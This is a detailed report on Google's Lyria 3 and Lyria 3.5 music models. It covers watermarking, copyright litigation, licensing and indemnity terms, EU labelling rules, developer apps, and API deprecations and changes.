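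In the Gemini app, users can also flag songs that may infringe someone's rights, according to The Decoder. Developers who let users publish songs should offer a similar reporting option. For an expensive advertising campaign, it would also be sensible to run the finished track through a music recognition service and have a musician listen to it.

### Artist names and artist voices

Two of Google's statements about prompts that refer to artists seem to conflict. In its launch announcement, Google said that "if a prompt names a creator, the model takes that as broad inspiration." In the developer guide, Google says it blocks prompts that request specific artists' voices.

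Google may treat naming an artist differently from asking for that artist's voice. "A heartbreak ballad in the style of Adele" uses her name to describe a style, and the model might respond with piano, a slow tempo and a powerful female singer who doesn't sound like her. "A heartbreak ballad sung by Adele" asks for her voice, so the filters should block it. The prompt rewriter may replace the name in the first kind of request with a description, but Google doesn't confirm this.

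A phrase like "Adele-style vocals" is harder to classify because it could refer to a general way of singing or to one person's voice, and Google doesn't say how it would treat such a prompt. The same prompt might also get different results in the Gemini app, which has its own language model between the user and Lyria.

Developers can avoid the problem by describing the music without naming anyone. This also reduces their legal risk, because imitating a famous voice can lead to a lawsuit even if nobody copies a recording. In 1988, a US appeals court allowed Bette Midler to sue Ford over a car advert in which another singer imitated her voice. In such a case, a saved prompt that named the singer could be used as evidence against the developer.

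### How SynthID marks a song

Every song from both Lyria 3 models contains SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content. Google DeepMind described the audio version when it introduced the first Lyria model in 2023. The software converts the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then adds a faint pattern to the spectrogram and converts the result back into sound. People can't hear the pattern, but a trained detector can find it.

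Because the watermark is part of the sound, renaming the file or deleting its metadata doesn't remove it. The watermark also has to survive MP3 compression, since MP3 is Lyria's default format.

Anyone can upload a file to the Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. According to PPC Land (2026), Google introduced this check for videos in December 2025. The app can identify which parts of a video contain the watermark and whether it is in the sound, the picture or both. Google extended the check to audio files when it launched Lyria 3 in the app in February 2026.

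A positive SynthID result is good evidence that Google's AI made at least part of the audio. A negative result is much weaker evidence that a song wasn't AI-generated, because it could come from Suno or another generator without SynthID, or editing could have damaged the watermark. A music platform that wants to find all AI-generated songs would need other methods too.

### Whether the watermark survives editing

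According to PPC Land, SynthID is designed to survive editing and reformatting. Google DeepMind says the audio watermark should withstand changes such as MP3 compression, added noise and altered speed. These are design goals, not measurements of how often the detector finds the watermark in a Lyria song after a particular edit.

Some common edits seem more likely than others to interfere with watermark detection. A fade at the end leaves most of the song untouched, but cutting a three-minute song to a five-second jingle leaves far less audio for the detector to check. Music played quietly under a speaker's voice may also be harder to check, and so may a song whose vocals have been removed with software.

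Developers who rely on the watermark can test whether it survives their app's edits. They could process 20 generated songs as their app would, then upload the results to the Gemini app. If it doesn't detect the watermark in several of them, their own saved songs and prompts are a more reliable record of what their app generated. People may also try to remove the watermark.

### What C2PA adds on Vertex AI

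Gupta and Miyara say that the Lyria 3 models on Vertex AI also support C2PA, an industry standard for attaching cryptographically signed information to a media file, such as which tool made it and when. Software can use the signature to detect whether someone has changed the information since the tool signed it.

C2PA metadata can hold more information than a watermark, and any company can build software that reads it. But it is easier to lose, because converting the file to another format or uploading it to a site that strips metadata can delete it. The watermark stays in the sound, so the two work best together.

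Google's developer guide for the Gemini API mentions only SynthID. Gupta and Miyara don't say whether Vertex AI adds the C2PA information automatically, so customers who need it can check a generated file with a C2PA reader.

### What Google says about the training data

Google says it trained Lyria 3 on materials that YouTube and Google have "a right to use under our terms of service, partner agreements, and applicable law." The sentence gives three possible grounds:

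- **Terms of service.** People who upload to YouTube give it permission to use their content. This suggests that Google may have used uploaded music.
- **Partner agreements.** Google has contracts with record companies, publishers and other rights holders.
- **Applicable law.** Some laws allow copying without permission. In the United States, the most important is fair use, which allows some unlicensed uses of protected works depending on factors such as their purpose and their effect on the market.

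Google doesn't say how much of the music each ground covers. It names no songs, artists or partners, even in the model card, and doesn't say whether artists could refuse. Google has acknowledged training Gemini and Veo on YouTube uploads but won't confirm whether it trained Lyria on them too, according to Shopifreaks' *Independent musicians sue Google over claims it used their YouTube uploads* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge.

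Musicians suing Google object to this lack of detail as well as to the training. In *Independent Musicians Sue Google Over Creation and Distribution of AI Music*, a press release from their law firm, Loevy, they complain that Google hasn't named any agreement or licence covering the training data, or described any way for artists to opt out.

### The musicians' case against Google

Sam Kogon, a New York singer-songwriter, and other independent musicians sued Google on 6 March 2026, less than three weeks before developers got access to Lyria 3. They filed the case, *Kogon v. Google*, in federal court in Illinois and want to represent other musicians in a class action. Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) reports that the group had already sued three other AI developers.

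The musicians accuse Google of copying millions of recordings, compositions and lyrics to train Lyria. They say the total is at least 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube*.

These two numbers come from different Google research papers. The 2022 paper describes collecting about 50 million internet music videos, taking 30 seconds from each and keeping 44 million clips, or nearly 370,000 hours. The 2023 paper describes training on 5 million clips totalling 280,000 hours. Both papers appeared before the first Lyria model. They are good evidence that Google had assembled huge music collections, and the musicians point out that neither paper mentions a licence or consent. But they don't establish that Google used the same collections for Lyria 3.

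The musicians also argue that Google had better options than a small company would, because it owns YouTube, runs Content ID, and has the money and contacts to license music. They say it copied the music because "copying was faster and cheaper."

They also accuse the company of removing information that identifies the artist, bypassing technical protections on music, and extracting "voiceprints" (biometric data about their voices) without the written consent that Illinois law requires.

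### Google's defence

On 8 June 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the whole case. It mainly argues that the musicians gave permission when they uploaded their songs to YouTube. In its brief, Google (2026) quotes terms that grant YouTube and its affiliates a worldwide, royalty-free licence to reproduce uploaded content and prepare "derivative works", meaning new works based on it. Google counts as an affiliate because both belong to Alphabet.

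Google reads this permission as covering use in connection with its business, including training Lyria. The musicians can reply that people who upload a song to find listeners don't expect to let Google train a model that competes with them. Google cites two decisions, from 2020 and 2022, in which courts relied on YouTube's terms to dismiss claims, but neither concerned AI training.

Another possible weakness of the licence is that uploaders can only license rights they hold. If a fan uploads a band's song without permission, the fan's agreement with YouTube doesn't bind the band. Kogon and the other plaintiffs are in a different position if they uploaded their own songs, as Google says they did. Whether they did is one of the facts still in dispute, according to the *Joint Initial Status Report* by lawyers for both sides (Kimbarovsky, Schapiro et al., 2026).

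Google also argues that the case rests on guesswork. By its account, the musicians' only reason to think it used their recordings is that the recordings were on YouTube while it developed Lyria. They haven't identified a single Lyria song that copies their work or a listener who mistook one for theirs. Google makes several narrower arguments too:

- Some of the musicians hadn't registered their copyrights before they sued, which US law requires.
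- Google isn't responsible for infringing songs that users make unless it encouraged them to infringe. It relies here on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*.
- The musicians haven't identified any step in which Google isolated their voices, so they have no basis for the voiceprint claim.

The lack of an example of a copied song weakens the musicians' case, but it matters less for their central claim, because copying a recording to train a model can infringe copyright even if the model never reproduces it. The YouTube licence is the only argument in Google's motion against that claim for the musicians who had registered their works. Google plans to argue fair use later if it has to.

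The court's decision on the licence could determine whether the public learns more about the training data. If the case continues, the musicians can demand internal documents from Google. Google wants to delay this stage until the judge rules on its motion, and the musicians oppose a delay.

On 29 August 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed the case as before Judge Sunil Harjani. The musicians have asked for money and for a court order to destroy training datasets and, where necessary, delete or modify the model's weights. Such an order could force Google to withdraw a model that developers depend on, but it seems unlikely soon because the case is at an early stage.

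A broad ruling that AI companies need licences wouldn't be entirely bad for Google. Complete Music Update's *Google had every opportunity to train its AI legally* notes that Google already has licensing deals and relationships across the music industry, while start-ups would have to build theirs from scratch.

### The Munich ruling on training

A German decision against Suno suggests that the "applicable law" part of Google's statement may not protect a model everywhere. On 31 July 2026, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, in a case about six musical works. According to PPC Land, the court applied US law to training done in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence. It also ordered Suno to stop offering the model in Germany.

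The ruling doesn't decide anything about Lyria. Constantin (2026), in *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*, reports that it concerned songs the model in that case had memorised and infringing songs it had produced, and nobody has shown either in the case against Google. Google also says it has permission for at least some of its training data. But the ruling means that training a model abroad may not prevent liability in Germany, so a company with many German customers would be wise to have a second source of music.

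### Commercial use and ownership

Developers can use Lyria's songs commercially through both the Gemini API and Vertex AI, but on Vertex AI this depends on an exception. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2026) normally limits previews to testing and forbids customers to show the output to anyone else, unless Google gives written permission. Google can give that permission in its documentation, and it does so on Google Cloud's Lyria 3 page. Companies may want to save a dated copy of that page.

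ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, an automated summary of the API's terms, lists a minimum age of 18 and a ban on competitive uses. The ban could affect developers who want to train another music model on Lyria's songs, so they may want to read the full terms first.

Google doesn't claim ownership of what its Gemini services generate and asks for no royalties, according to Terms.Law's *What Gemini's Terms Actually Say*. But the developer doesn't necessarily get a copyright, because US law protects only work by a human author. A song made from a one-line prompt may have no protection at all, so a company might have no copyright claim against a rival that copied its generated jingle.

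Human contributions are easier to protect. If a user writes the lyrics, they can own the copyright in those words even if they can't own the melody Lyria generates. Terms.Law advises editing the output substantially and keeping records of creative decisions. A musician who rearranges a Lyria song and records a new guitar part has a better claim than someone who publishes the original file, although the claim may cover only the musician's additions.

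Generated music avoids the common expense of licensing an existing recording. PPC Land gives the example of Sony Music, which sued the supermarket company Kroger in August 2026 over 392 songs in social media posts. Sony asked for $58.8 million, or $150,000 per song, the maximum US law sets for deliberate infringement of one work. A company that used Lyria for such posts wouldn't need Sony's permission to use a recording, but it could still face a claim if a generated song copied one of Sony's.

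### Google's indemnity and Lyria 3

For some of its AI services, Google offers business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover legal claims against them. Google Cloud explains that the indemnity has two parts. One covers claims that Google infringed someone's rights by training on their work. The other covers claims about the content the customer generated.

Lyria 3 doesn't appear to qualify. As of 22 April 2026, four weeks after the launch, Google Cloud's list of covered services named five families of models on Vertex AI (Codey, Gemini, Imagen, PaLM and Veo) but not Lyria (Google Cloud, 2026). The list also covers only "generally available" versions, so even if Google added Lyria, Lyria 3 wouldn't qualify while it remained in preview.

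Google's marketing has been less clear about this. When Google Cloud announced the first Lyria model on Vertex AI in April 2025, it mentioned Lyria in one sentence and promised indemnity for "a range of our products" in the next. A reader could easily assume that the range included Lyria.

Other Google terms have been stricter about previews. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes 2023 terms for Google Workspace, the company's office software, under which no Google indemnity covered previews. Those terms don't govern Vertex AI, but they also suggest that previews may not be covered.

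The promise has exceptions even for models on the list. According to a copy of the clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, the customer has to pay for the service with real money, not credits. Google also won't cover claims over content that the customer keeps using after a rights holder complains, or trademark claims that arise from using the content in business. The trademark exception could matter for a jingle, which companies often use to identify a brand.

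Developers should therefore assume they would pay for their own defence if sued over a Lyria 3 song. The risk is probably small for a birthday greeting that one person hears. A company planning a national advertising campaign should ask Google for a written indemnity or consider a music service that includes one. Google updates its list, so the current version is worth checking first.

### Customer data

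According to ConductAtlas, Google may use prompts and responses from the free tier of the Gemini API to improve its products, but it doesn't use those from paid requests. Lyria 3 has no free tier, so the rule for paid requests should apply to every song.

Developers can still lose this protection by accident. Suppose an app asks a free Gemini model to turn a user's family story into lyrics, then sends the lyrics to Lyria. Google may use the story because the Gemini request is unpaid, even though the Lyria request is paid. Paying for both models avoids this. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* extends the rules for paid data to free use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so the problem mainly affects developers elsewhere.

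The Interactions API stores paid requests as well as unpaid ones unless the developer turns storage off, even when Google does not use the data to improve its products.

On Vertex AI, Google handles personal data under its Cloud Data Processing Addendum, a contract covering what it may do with that data on a customer's behalf. Companies that send photos of their own customers or songs about named people will often need such a contract to comply with European privacy law.

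| | Gemini API | Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use of songs | Allowed | Allowed under the notice on the Lyria 3 page |
| Marking | SynthID | SynthID, with support for C2PA |
| Personal data | Rules for paid services | Cloud Data Processing Addendum |
| Indemnity | The Vertex AI entry on Google's list doesn't apply | Lyria wasn't on the April 2026 list |

Vertex AI has clearer terms for personal data than the Gemini API and may produce better-labelled files. But it doesn't seem to offer Lyria customers any more protection against the biggest legal risk, a copyright claim over a song.

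### Marking and labelling under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets rules for disclosing AI-generated content. It took effect on 2 August 2026, and violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The article gives different duties to providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark generated audio so that machines can recognise it. PPC Land considers an inaudible watermark sufficient. That may be slightly overconfident, because the Act also requires the marking to be robust and to work across different systems, as far as technically possible. A platform can recognise SynthID only if it checks for it, which is one reason to keep any C2PA information in the file.

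A developer can also become a provider under the Act, which uses the term for anyone who puts an AI system on the market under their own name. That may well include a company that sells a songwriting app built on Lyria. The company can probably rely on Google's watermark, but it should check that its own processing doesn't damage the watermark.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extra time for providers whose systems were already on the market before August 2026. The date that applies to each provider depends on the final text of the law. The extra time makes little practical difference for Lyria 3 because Google has watermarked the model's songs since launch.

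Deployers have to tell people when they publish a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-generated content that resembles real people, places or events and could pass for genuine. A watermark that listeners can't hear doesn't meet this requirement. Background music for a cooking video would rarely count as a deepfake, but a fake recording of a famous singer endorsing a politician almost certainly would, even if it got past Google's filters. For clearly artistic or satirical works, the Act allows a more discreet notice that doesn't spoil the work.

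Some platforms have their own disclosure systems. In July 2026, Google introduced a panel that shows how an advert was made. Google fills it in automatically for material from its own advertising tools, but advertisers have to declare other AI-generated material themselves. PPC Land says they must declare songs downloaded from the Gemini app, and the same presumably applies to songs from the API. Apple Music has introduced tags for AI-generated music and relies on record labels and distributors to add them. An app that helps users release songs should therefore disclose that Lyria made them, or the label may not know to add a tag.

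## What developers first built

Google released four demo apps with the Lyria 3 models, and by August 2026 several companies had added Lyria to their video, marketing and design tools. Independent developers connected the models to a desktop music editor and to AI assistants. Little public information exists about how many people used any of these.

### Google's video soundtrack demo

One demo makes background music for a video. It uses two AI models:

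1. The user uploads a video.
2. Gemini 3 Flash analyses it and writes a music prompt.
3. Lyria composes an instrumental from the prompt.
4. The app plays the music with the video.

Lyria receives only the prompt, not the video, so the timing of what Google calls "synchronized background music" depends on how precisely Gemini describes the video and how closely Lyria follows the description.

Gemini may place an event slightly too late. AI Engineer's *Build & deploy AI-powered apps* (2026), a write-up of the conference workshop, reports that Paige Bailey, an engineering lead for developer relations at Google DeepMind, analysed a video in AI Studio in April 2026 at the default one frame per second. At that rate, a skateboarder who lands at 13.4 seconds first appears on the ground in the frame at 14 seconds. Suppose Gemini then prompts Lyria for a drum hit at 14 seconds in a piece at 100 BPM.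 Each bar lasts 2.4 seconds, so the nearest bar starts at 14.4 seconds. If Lyria rounds to the nearest bar, as Artlist says it often does, the drum hit comes one second after the landing.

Lyria's music may also not match the requested timing at all. Guillaume Vernade, a developer advocate at Google DeepMind, asked for ten seconds of fast acoustic guitar, ten seconds of piano and then a full band, but the music didn't follow that sequence, according to AI Engineer's *Let's go Bananas with GenMedia* (2026).

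The music can also be the wrong length. When Sonilo tested the later Lyria 3.5 in the Gemini app, it shortened a video to 54 seconds and asked for new music of the same length. The music lasted about 64 seconds, so the video ended about ten seconds before the song did.

An app can correct the timing of one event by moving the whole track. In the skateboard example, cutting the first second of the music moves the drum hit to 13.4 seconds. This won't work for several events at irregular intervals, where it is easier to generate the music first and edit the video to fit it. A slow travel video needs only the right mood and length, and a fade-out can fix the length. *Lyria 3 Pro: Generate 3-Min Songs with Section Timestamps*, a summary of a video tutorial, also says the method works best with simpler videos, but gives no measurements.

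Lyria 3 Clip suits videos of up to 30 seconds, and Lyria 3 Pro suits longer ones. Analysing the video adds little to the cost. Bailey's five minutes of video used about 27,600 tokens, which would cost about 1.4 cents at Gemini 3 Flash's price.

### The alarm clock, Lyria Studio and Lyria Rhythm

The alarm clock demo wakes the user with a new song each morning. The lyrics cover the weather, the user's location, the time and date, and calendar events. The app has to collect this information and put it in the prompt.

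Lyria 3 Clip is the better model for this app. Thirty seconds is long enough for the weather and an appointment or two, and a daily song costs $14.60 a year, half as much as with Lyria 3 Pro. The main risk is that the song leaves something out or gets it wrong. The app can check the returned lyrics against the calendar, but it should also show the appointments on the screen in case the singing is unclear. It needs an ordinary alarm sound for mornings when the request fails.

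Lyria Studio is an app by Vernade for setting up a song's style and lyrics. At the April workshop, Bailey used it to make a theme song for a vegan, basketball-themed food truck. Bailey chose an electronic dance style and added Lego bricks to the brief, and an audience member picked Spanish as the language. The lyrics mentioned the truck, a basketball team and colourful Lego pieces, with the refrain "La fiesta vegana". Bailey made a clip, which is enough for trying out an idea, but a song with verses and a bridge would need Lyria 3 Pro. Developers can inspect the app's source code and adapt it to build their own music editors.

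Google's announcement lists Lyria Rhythm without describing it. If it is a tool for making beats, as the name suggests, Lyria 3 Clip would suit it best because beats usually repeat in short loops.

### A soundtrack for *The Wind in the Willows*

Vernade's workshop also included a larger project, a notebook of runnable code that turns a book into pictures, video, narration and music. In Vernade's example, *The Wind in the Willows*, Gemini wrote a music prompt for each chapter, and Lyria 3 Clip made a track from each prompt. Vernade estimated that running the whole notebook cost about $1, most of it for video.

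The first tracks were instrumentals, pastoral for the riverbank, more adventurous for the open road and tense for the dark forest. Vernade then asked for songs that told the story of each chapter. The lyrics covered the right events, such as Mole abandoning his cleaning, but the themes stayed close to those of the instrumentals. Gemini had written all the prompts in one chat and tended to reuse ideas from earlier in the chat. This makes a soundtrack more consistent, but a developer who wants more variety could start a new chat for each chapter.

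Vernade said each clip took only a few seconds to generate. Sending the book to Gemini again and writing the prompts took longer, so an app like this may gain more speed from shortening the text it sends to Gemini than from using a faster music model.

The workshop also showed in more detail what the API returns with a song. The lyrics included the timings that Google Cloud had advertised, with one line starting at 4.8 seconds. Vernade could also get the lyrics before the audio by using the streaming version of `generateContent`, which returns a response in pieces. An app could generate a cover image from the lyrics while waiting for the audio.

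In another test, Vernade sent Lyria a photo of a handwritten shopping list for pot-au-feu, a French beef stew, and asked for an epic quest with opera voices. In the song, beef shank and ribs were prizes and "bouquet garni" was the chorus. Text in a photo can therefore end up in the lyrics, although it is still unclear how the API passes images to the model.

Other results were less successful. A song in several languages had occasional pronunciation errors, and a Shakespearean speech came with background music Vernade hadn't wanted. Vernade works for Google and played only a few examples, so the workshop is evidence of what the models can do but not of how often they succeed.

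### Artlist and Freepik

Google named two business customers when it announced both models on Vertex AI in April 2026. Artlist lets its stock music customers generate songs with Lyria 3, and Freepik offers stock images and AI tools for designers. Gupta and Miyara published a statement from each company, so both statements are part of Google's marketing.

Roee Peled, Artlist's chief product and technology officer, said Lyria 3 offers "an unprecedented level of creative control and high-fidelity output" and that Artlist combines the model with the work of its own music experts. Carlos Perez, an engineering lead at Freepik, said the model's control reduces the number of attempts users need and makes music generation "far more predictable and usable in real-world creative pipelines".

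Neither company gave figures. Freepik could have supported its claim by publishing how many songs its users generate on average before keeping one, with Lyria 3 and with an earlier model. Artlist is more cautious in its advice to customers than in its statement for Google, telling customers that the models are poor at following requests for a key or audio effects.

Artlist's help pages and prompt tips are good evidence that its customers can use the feature. Perez refers to Freepik's clients making music but doesn't describe the product or say how many clients use it.

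### Google Vids, Typeface and invideo

Google added both models to Google Vids on the day of the developer launch. Users write their own prompts, such as one for an upbeat pop song about a product they are presenting, and get a clip of about 30 seconds or a track of up to three minutes, according to Google (2026).

Typeface, a marketing software company, offers a Video Agent that turns a brief or existing footage into a finished video. In its June 2026 update, Typeface said the software could now detect a video's "duration and vibe" and use Lyria to make a matching track. The company didn't specify which Lyria model it uses or how it connects to Google.

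Two other features of the Video Agent could make it harder to match the music to the video. Typeface sets no limit on the length of the videos it generates, so a video longer than a Lyria 3 Pro song would need several songs or a repeated one. Users can also replace or retime a single scene without changing the rest of the video. If the new scene is shorter, the music no longer fits, and Lyria can't edit a finished song. Typeface would have to trim the music or generate a new track, which is where Sonilo had trouble.

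The music feature appeared to be available to customers immediately, but an ad resizing tool in the same update had a waiting list. PPC Land's *Typeface limits new ad resizing tool to waitlist as demand builds* (2026) notes that Typeface published no figures on adoption or time saved.

invideo, which sells an AI video maker, also offers Lyria. Its users can choose from three versions in the Music tab, according to invideo's *Google Lyria Explained* (2026), last updated on 7 August. Like Typeface, invideo puts the music generator where people are already editing a video, so they don't have to download a song from one service and upload it to another.

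At launch, Google also suggested that businesses use Lyria 3 Pro for game soundtracks, but none of the companies above is a game studio.

### Independent projects

The most ambitious independent project is Lyria Studio, a desktop music editor for Mac, Windows and Linux. It has the same name as Google's demo but appears to have no connection with it. Users draw a diagram that links prompts, instruments and vocals. Lyria RealTime streams the instrumental parts, and Lyria 3 Pro generates the vocals as separate clips. Users then arrange both on a timeline, adjust volume and pitch, and export the song.

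Combining the two models is a clever way around their limits, since Lyria RealTime doesn't generate sung lyrics and Lyria 3 Pro can't respond to changes while the music plays. But Lyria 3 Pro can't use the instrumental as input when it generates the vocals, so the two parts will clash unless they have the same tempo and key. Users can request a matching tempo and key in the prompts and correct small differences in pitch afterwards.

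Some Mac users may see a warning that the app is damaged when installing it. The website gives them a command that gets past the warning by removing the marker that makes macOS check downloaded software before opening it. The website doesn't name the developer, so users should be careful about skipping this check.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers, can make music during a chat. According to OpenClaw's *Music generation*, from a June 2026 version of the software, the assistant handles the request in the background, so the user can keep chatting, and posts the song when it is ready. OpenClaw also works with music services other than Lyria, including MiniMax.

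OpenClaw's sample settings use Lyria 3 Clip first and switch to MiniMax Music 2.6 if it fails. A fallback like this would have kept an app working during the faults of late May, but the second model may produce different music from the same prompt, so developers should test their prompts on both. According to OpenClaw, generation typically takes 30 seconds to three minutes, depending on the service and the length of the music.

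Another developer has published a plugin on the website of LM Studio, a program for running language models on a personal computer. The plugin gives the language model a tool named `generate_audio`, which sends a prompt to Lyria 3 Pro through Google's API. The language model only has to write the prompt, since the other settings have defaults. People often choose LM Studio to keep their data on their own computer, but any lyrics or personal details in the prompt go to Google.

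OpenClaw's documentation and the plugin's code explain how the connections work, but they don't include any songs or user feedback.

### How many people used the models

The clearest usage figure comes from Replicate, a service that gives developers access to many companies' AI models. By 25 April 2026, a month after the launch, it had counted 31,800 runs of Lyria 3 Clip, or about 1,000 a day. At Google's price, the clips would have cost less than $1,300 in total. One developer testing an app could account for thousands of runs, so the figure doesn't show how many people used the model.

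The figure for Lyria 3 Pro is rougher. An undated copy of OpenRouter's page *Lyria 3 Pro Preview* shows 58,000 prompt tokens in a day, which would be about 120 to 580 requests if prompts averaged between 100 and 500 tokens.

Both figures cover only developers who used an intermediary. Google doesn't appear to have published the number of songs made through its own API, which could be much higher. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, but that includes people who used it for any purpose.

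## Changes to the preview and the arrival of Lyria 3.5

As of early December 2026, Lyria 3.5 is Google's model for full songs, and Lyria 3 Clip is still its model for 30-second clips. Google's music guide no longer includes Lyria 3 Pro. Google doesn't appear to have set a shutdown date for either of the March models, but it has withdrawn other previews at short notice.

### How much notice developers get

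Google's *Gemini 弃用* (2025), a Chinese version of its deprecations page, defines a deprecated model as one that Google has announced it will stop supporting and soon turn off. Once Google shuts the model down, requests to it no longer work.

Vu_Thanh_Tung, in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, asked on Google's forum how much warning developers get before Google retires a preview. The reply was at least two weeks. The changelog from Google (2026) shows that the company usually keeps to this, but not always:

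| Preview model | Announcement | Shutdown date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 14 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 16 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (September 2025 version) | 10 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 21 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 28 May 2026 | 25 June 2026 | 28 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 4 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 42 days |

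Stable models don't always give developers more time than previews do. In June 2026, Google shut down the stable versions of Veo 2 and Veo 3 after giving 15 days' notice in its changelog. It replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, another stable model, eight weeks after releasing it.

### Code that names a withdrawn model

The forum reply also warned that requests to a retired model fail with a 404 error, except those using `gemini-flash-latest`, an ID that Google periodically points at a newer model. Google's music guide lists no such ID for Lyria. A retired ID typically returns a 404 error on Vertex AI too, according to Google Cloud's *Model versions*.

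Google sometimes redirects requests instead. After it shut down the Gemini 3 Pro preview, it pointed the old ID at Gemini 3.1 Pro. In November 2026, it announced the deprecation of a preview of its embedding model and began sending requests for it to the stable version the same day, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

Requests to Lyria 3 Pro could return a 404 error or be redirected to another model. A 404 error would stop an app from making songs, but the developer would notice. With a redirect, the app would keep working but its music would change, and a carefully tuned prompt might stop producing the style users expect. Developers can prepare for a 404 error by keeping the model ID in a setting and having the app switch to `lyria-3.5` if the error occurs.

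### From 48 kHz to 44.1 kHz

Google gave the sample rate of both models as 48 kHz in its launch notes, and the Hindi version of its guide had the same figure in early April. By May, the Hebrew version had 44.1 kHz, as do later guides. The changelog doesn't list a change to the audio, so the first figure was probably a mistake. Google hadn't corrected the March entry by October.

Listeners wouldn't notice the difference between 48 kHz and 44.1 kHz audio. A recording can hold frequencies up to half its sample rate, so the limits are 24 kHz and 22.05 kHz. Both are above the highest frequency people can hear, which is about 20 kHz.

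The wrong figure can still cause trouble in code. MP3 and WAV files record their own sample rate, so ordinary players get it right. But suppose a game decodes a three-minute song into raw measurements and plays them at 48,000 per second because the developer copied that number from the launch notes. The song would then last:

180 seconds × 44,100 ÷ 48,000 ≈ 165 seconds

It would also sound about one and a half semitones too high. The game should read the sample rate from the file instead. Video projects often use 48 kHz, but editing software converts the audio automatically.

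### From `outputs` to `steps`

The change that broke existing programs came in May and June 2026, when Google restructured the responses of the Interactions API. Until then, a response had a flat list called `outputs`. A program could find the song like this:

```python
for output in result.outputs:
    if output.type == "audio":
        song = output.data
```

In the new format, the response has a list of `steps`, and the song is inside a step's `content`. The sea shanty program shown earlier already reads this format.

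Google announced the change on 6 May and introduced it in three stages, which it set out in a Google migration guide:

- **7 May.** Google released version 2.0.0 of its Python and JavaScript libraries, which support only the new format. Programs that called the API directly could try the new format by adding a header, a line of extra information sent with the request.
- **26 May.** The new format became the default. Programs that called the API directly could keep the old one for a while with a different header.
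- **8 June.** Google removed the old format. Programs still using version 1 of the libraries stopped working properly.

A program that wasn't updated by the deadline could send a valid request but fail to find the song in the response. Google charges for songs it delivers, so if the program retried automatically, its developer would probably have paid for each attempt.

Google also replaced the `response_modalities` field, which programs used to request audio, with `response_format`. Apps that stream responses had to handle new event names, such as `step.delta` instead of `content.delta`.

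Google made these changes to prepare for features such as steering a model while it works and letting it call tools in the background. Lyria can't call tools, so music developers had to update their code for little benefit. Programs using the older `generateContent` format needed no changes, according to the Python library's release notes, *2.0.0 (2026-05-07)* (2026).

The Interactions API was still in beta at the time, as it had been since December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents*. Now that it is generally available, another breaking change this large seems less likely.

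Google had said it would refuse its older type of API key from September 2026, but it may not have done so. On 26 September, Tech Dev Notes reported that Google had removed this warning from its documentation. Google may only have postponed the deadline, so replacing an old key is still sensible.

### The release of Lyria 3.5

Google launched Lyria 3.5 on 29 July 2026 in Google Flow Music, an app for making songs. It added the model to the Gemini API about five weeks later, on 3 September. Developers had waited about as long for Lyria 3.

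On the evening of 3 September, Google's API documentation listed two previews, Lyria 3.5 Clip at $0.04 and Lyria 3.5 Pro at $0.08, according to Tech Dev Notes. Sixteen hours later, Tech Dev Notes recorded that Google had removed both pages and listed a single model instead, `lyria-3.5`, which makes full songs for $0.08. Google went back to recommending Lyria 3 Clip for short clips.

Google didn't explain the switch. The documentation for the two previews seems to have been written in a hurry, since Google's Korean page for Lyria 3.5 Clip listed the Pro version's ID as its model code. Any developer who copied an ID from these pages on the first evening should replace it.

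Google's model page first labelled `lyria-3.5` a preview, although the word wasn't in its ID. In mid-September, Google relabelled the model as stable and edited the 3 September changelog entry to describe it as generally available, so anyone reading the changelog would now think it had been stable from the first day. PPC Land's *Google's Lyria 3.5 puts full-length AI songs in Gemini and the API* (2026) instead gives the release date as 4 September, when Google announced the model publicly.

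Lyria 3.5 works much like Lyria 3 Pro. It has the same kinds of input and output and the same input limit, and neither model supports editing or repeatable results. Google doesn't offer Lyria 3.5 through the Batch API or Flex, a slower, cheaper service introduced in April 2026.

Google's advice to try prompts on the clip model is now a little less useful, because a developer who follows it drafts on Lyria 3 Clip and makes the final song on the newer Lyria 3.5, which may produce different results from the same prompt. Asking Lyria 3.5 for a short song would be a more reliable test, although it costs $0.08 instead of $0.04.

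### Google's claims about the new model

According to Google (2026), Lyria 3.5 produces richer melodies and better lyrics that follow the prompt more closely. Google also says the singing is more expressive, with better pronunciation, and that users can control tempo and length more easily. In September, Google added that the arrangements are richer and the tracks have higher fidelity. Neither announcement includes measurements.

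The outside evidence is limited and doesn't show a clear improvement. In the Artificial Analysis listening tests, Lyria 3.5 scored about the same as Lyria 3 Pro for vocals and slightly lower for instrumentals. Listeners vote for the song they prefer overall, so better pronunciation might not show up in the results if something else got worse.

In Sonilo's two tests of length, one result was nearly exact and the other was about ten seconds too long. Without the same tests on Lyria 3 Pro, these results can't show whether control over length has improved.

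The better reason to choose Lyria 3.5 is its stable status, which may also bring higher request limits than a preview gets.

### The March models in December 2026

On 3 September, Google described both March models as previous-generation, and its deprecations page named the two Lyria 3.5 previews as their replacements. When Google merged those previews the next day, it made Lyria 3 Clip the recommended clip model again but did not bring back Lyria 3 Pro. The October version of Google's guide, *Lyria 3.5 で音楽を生成する*, lists only Lyria 3 Clip and Lyria 3.5.

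| Model | Status | Recommended for new projects? |
|---|---|---|
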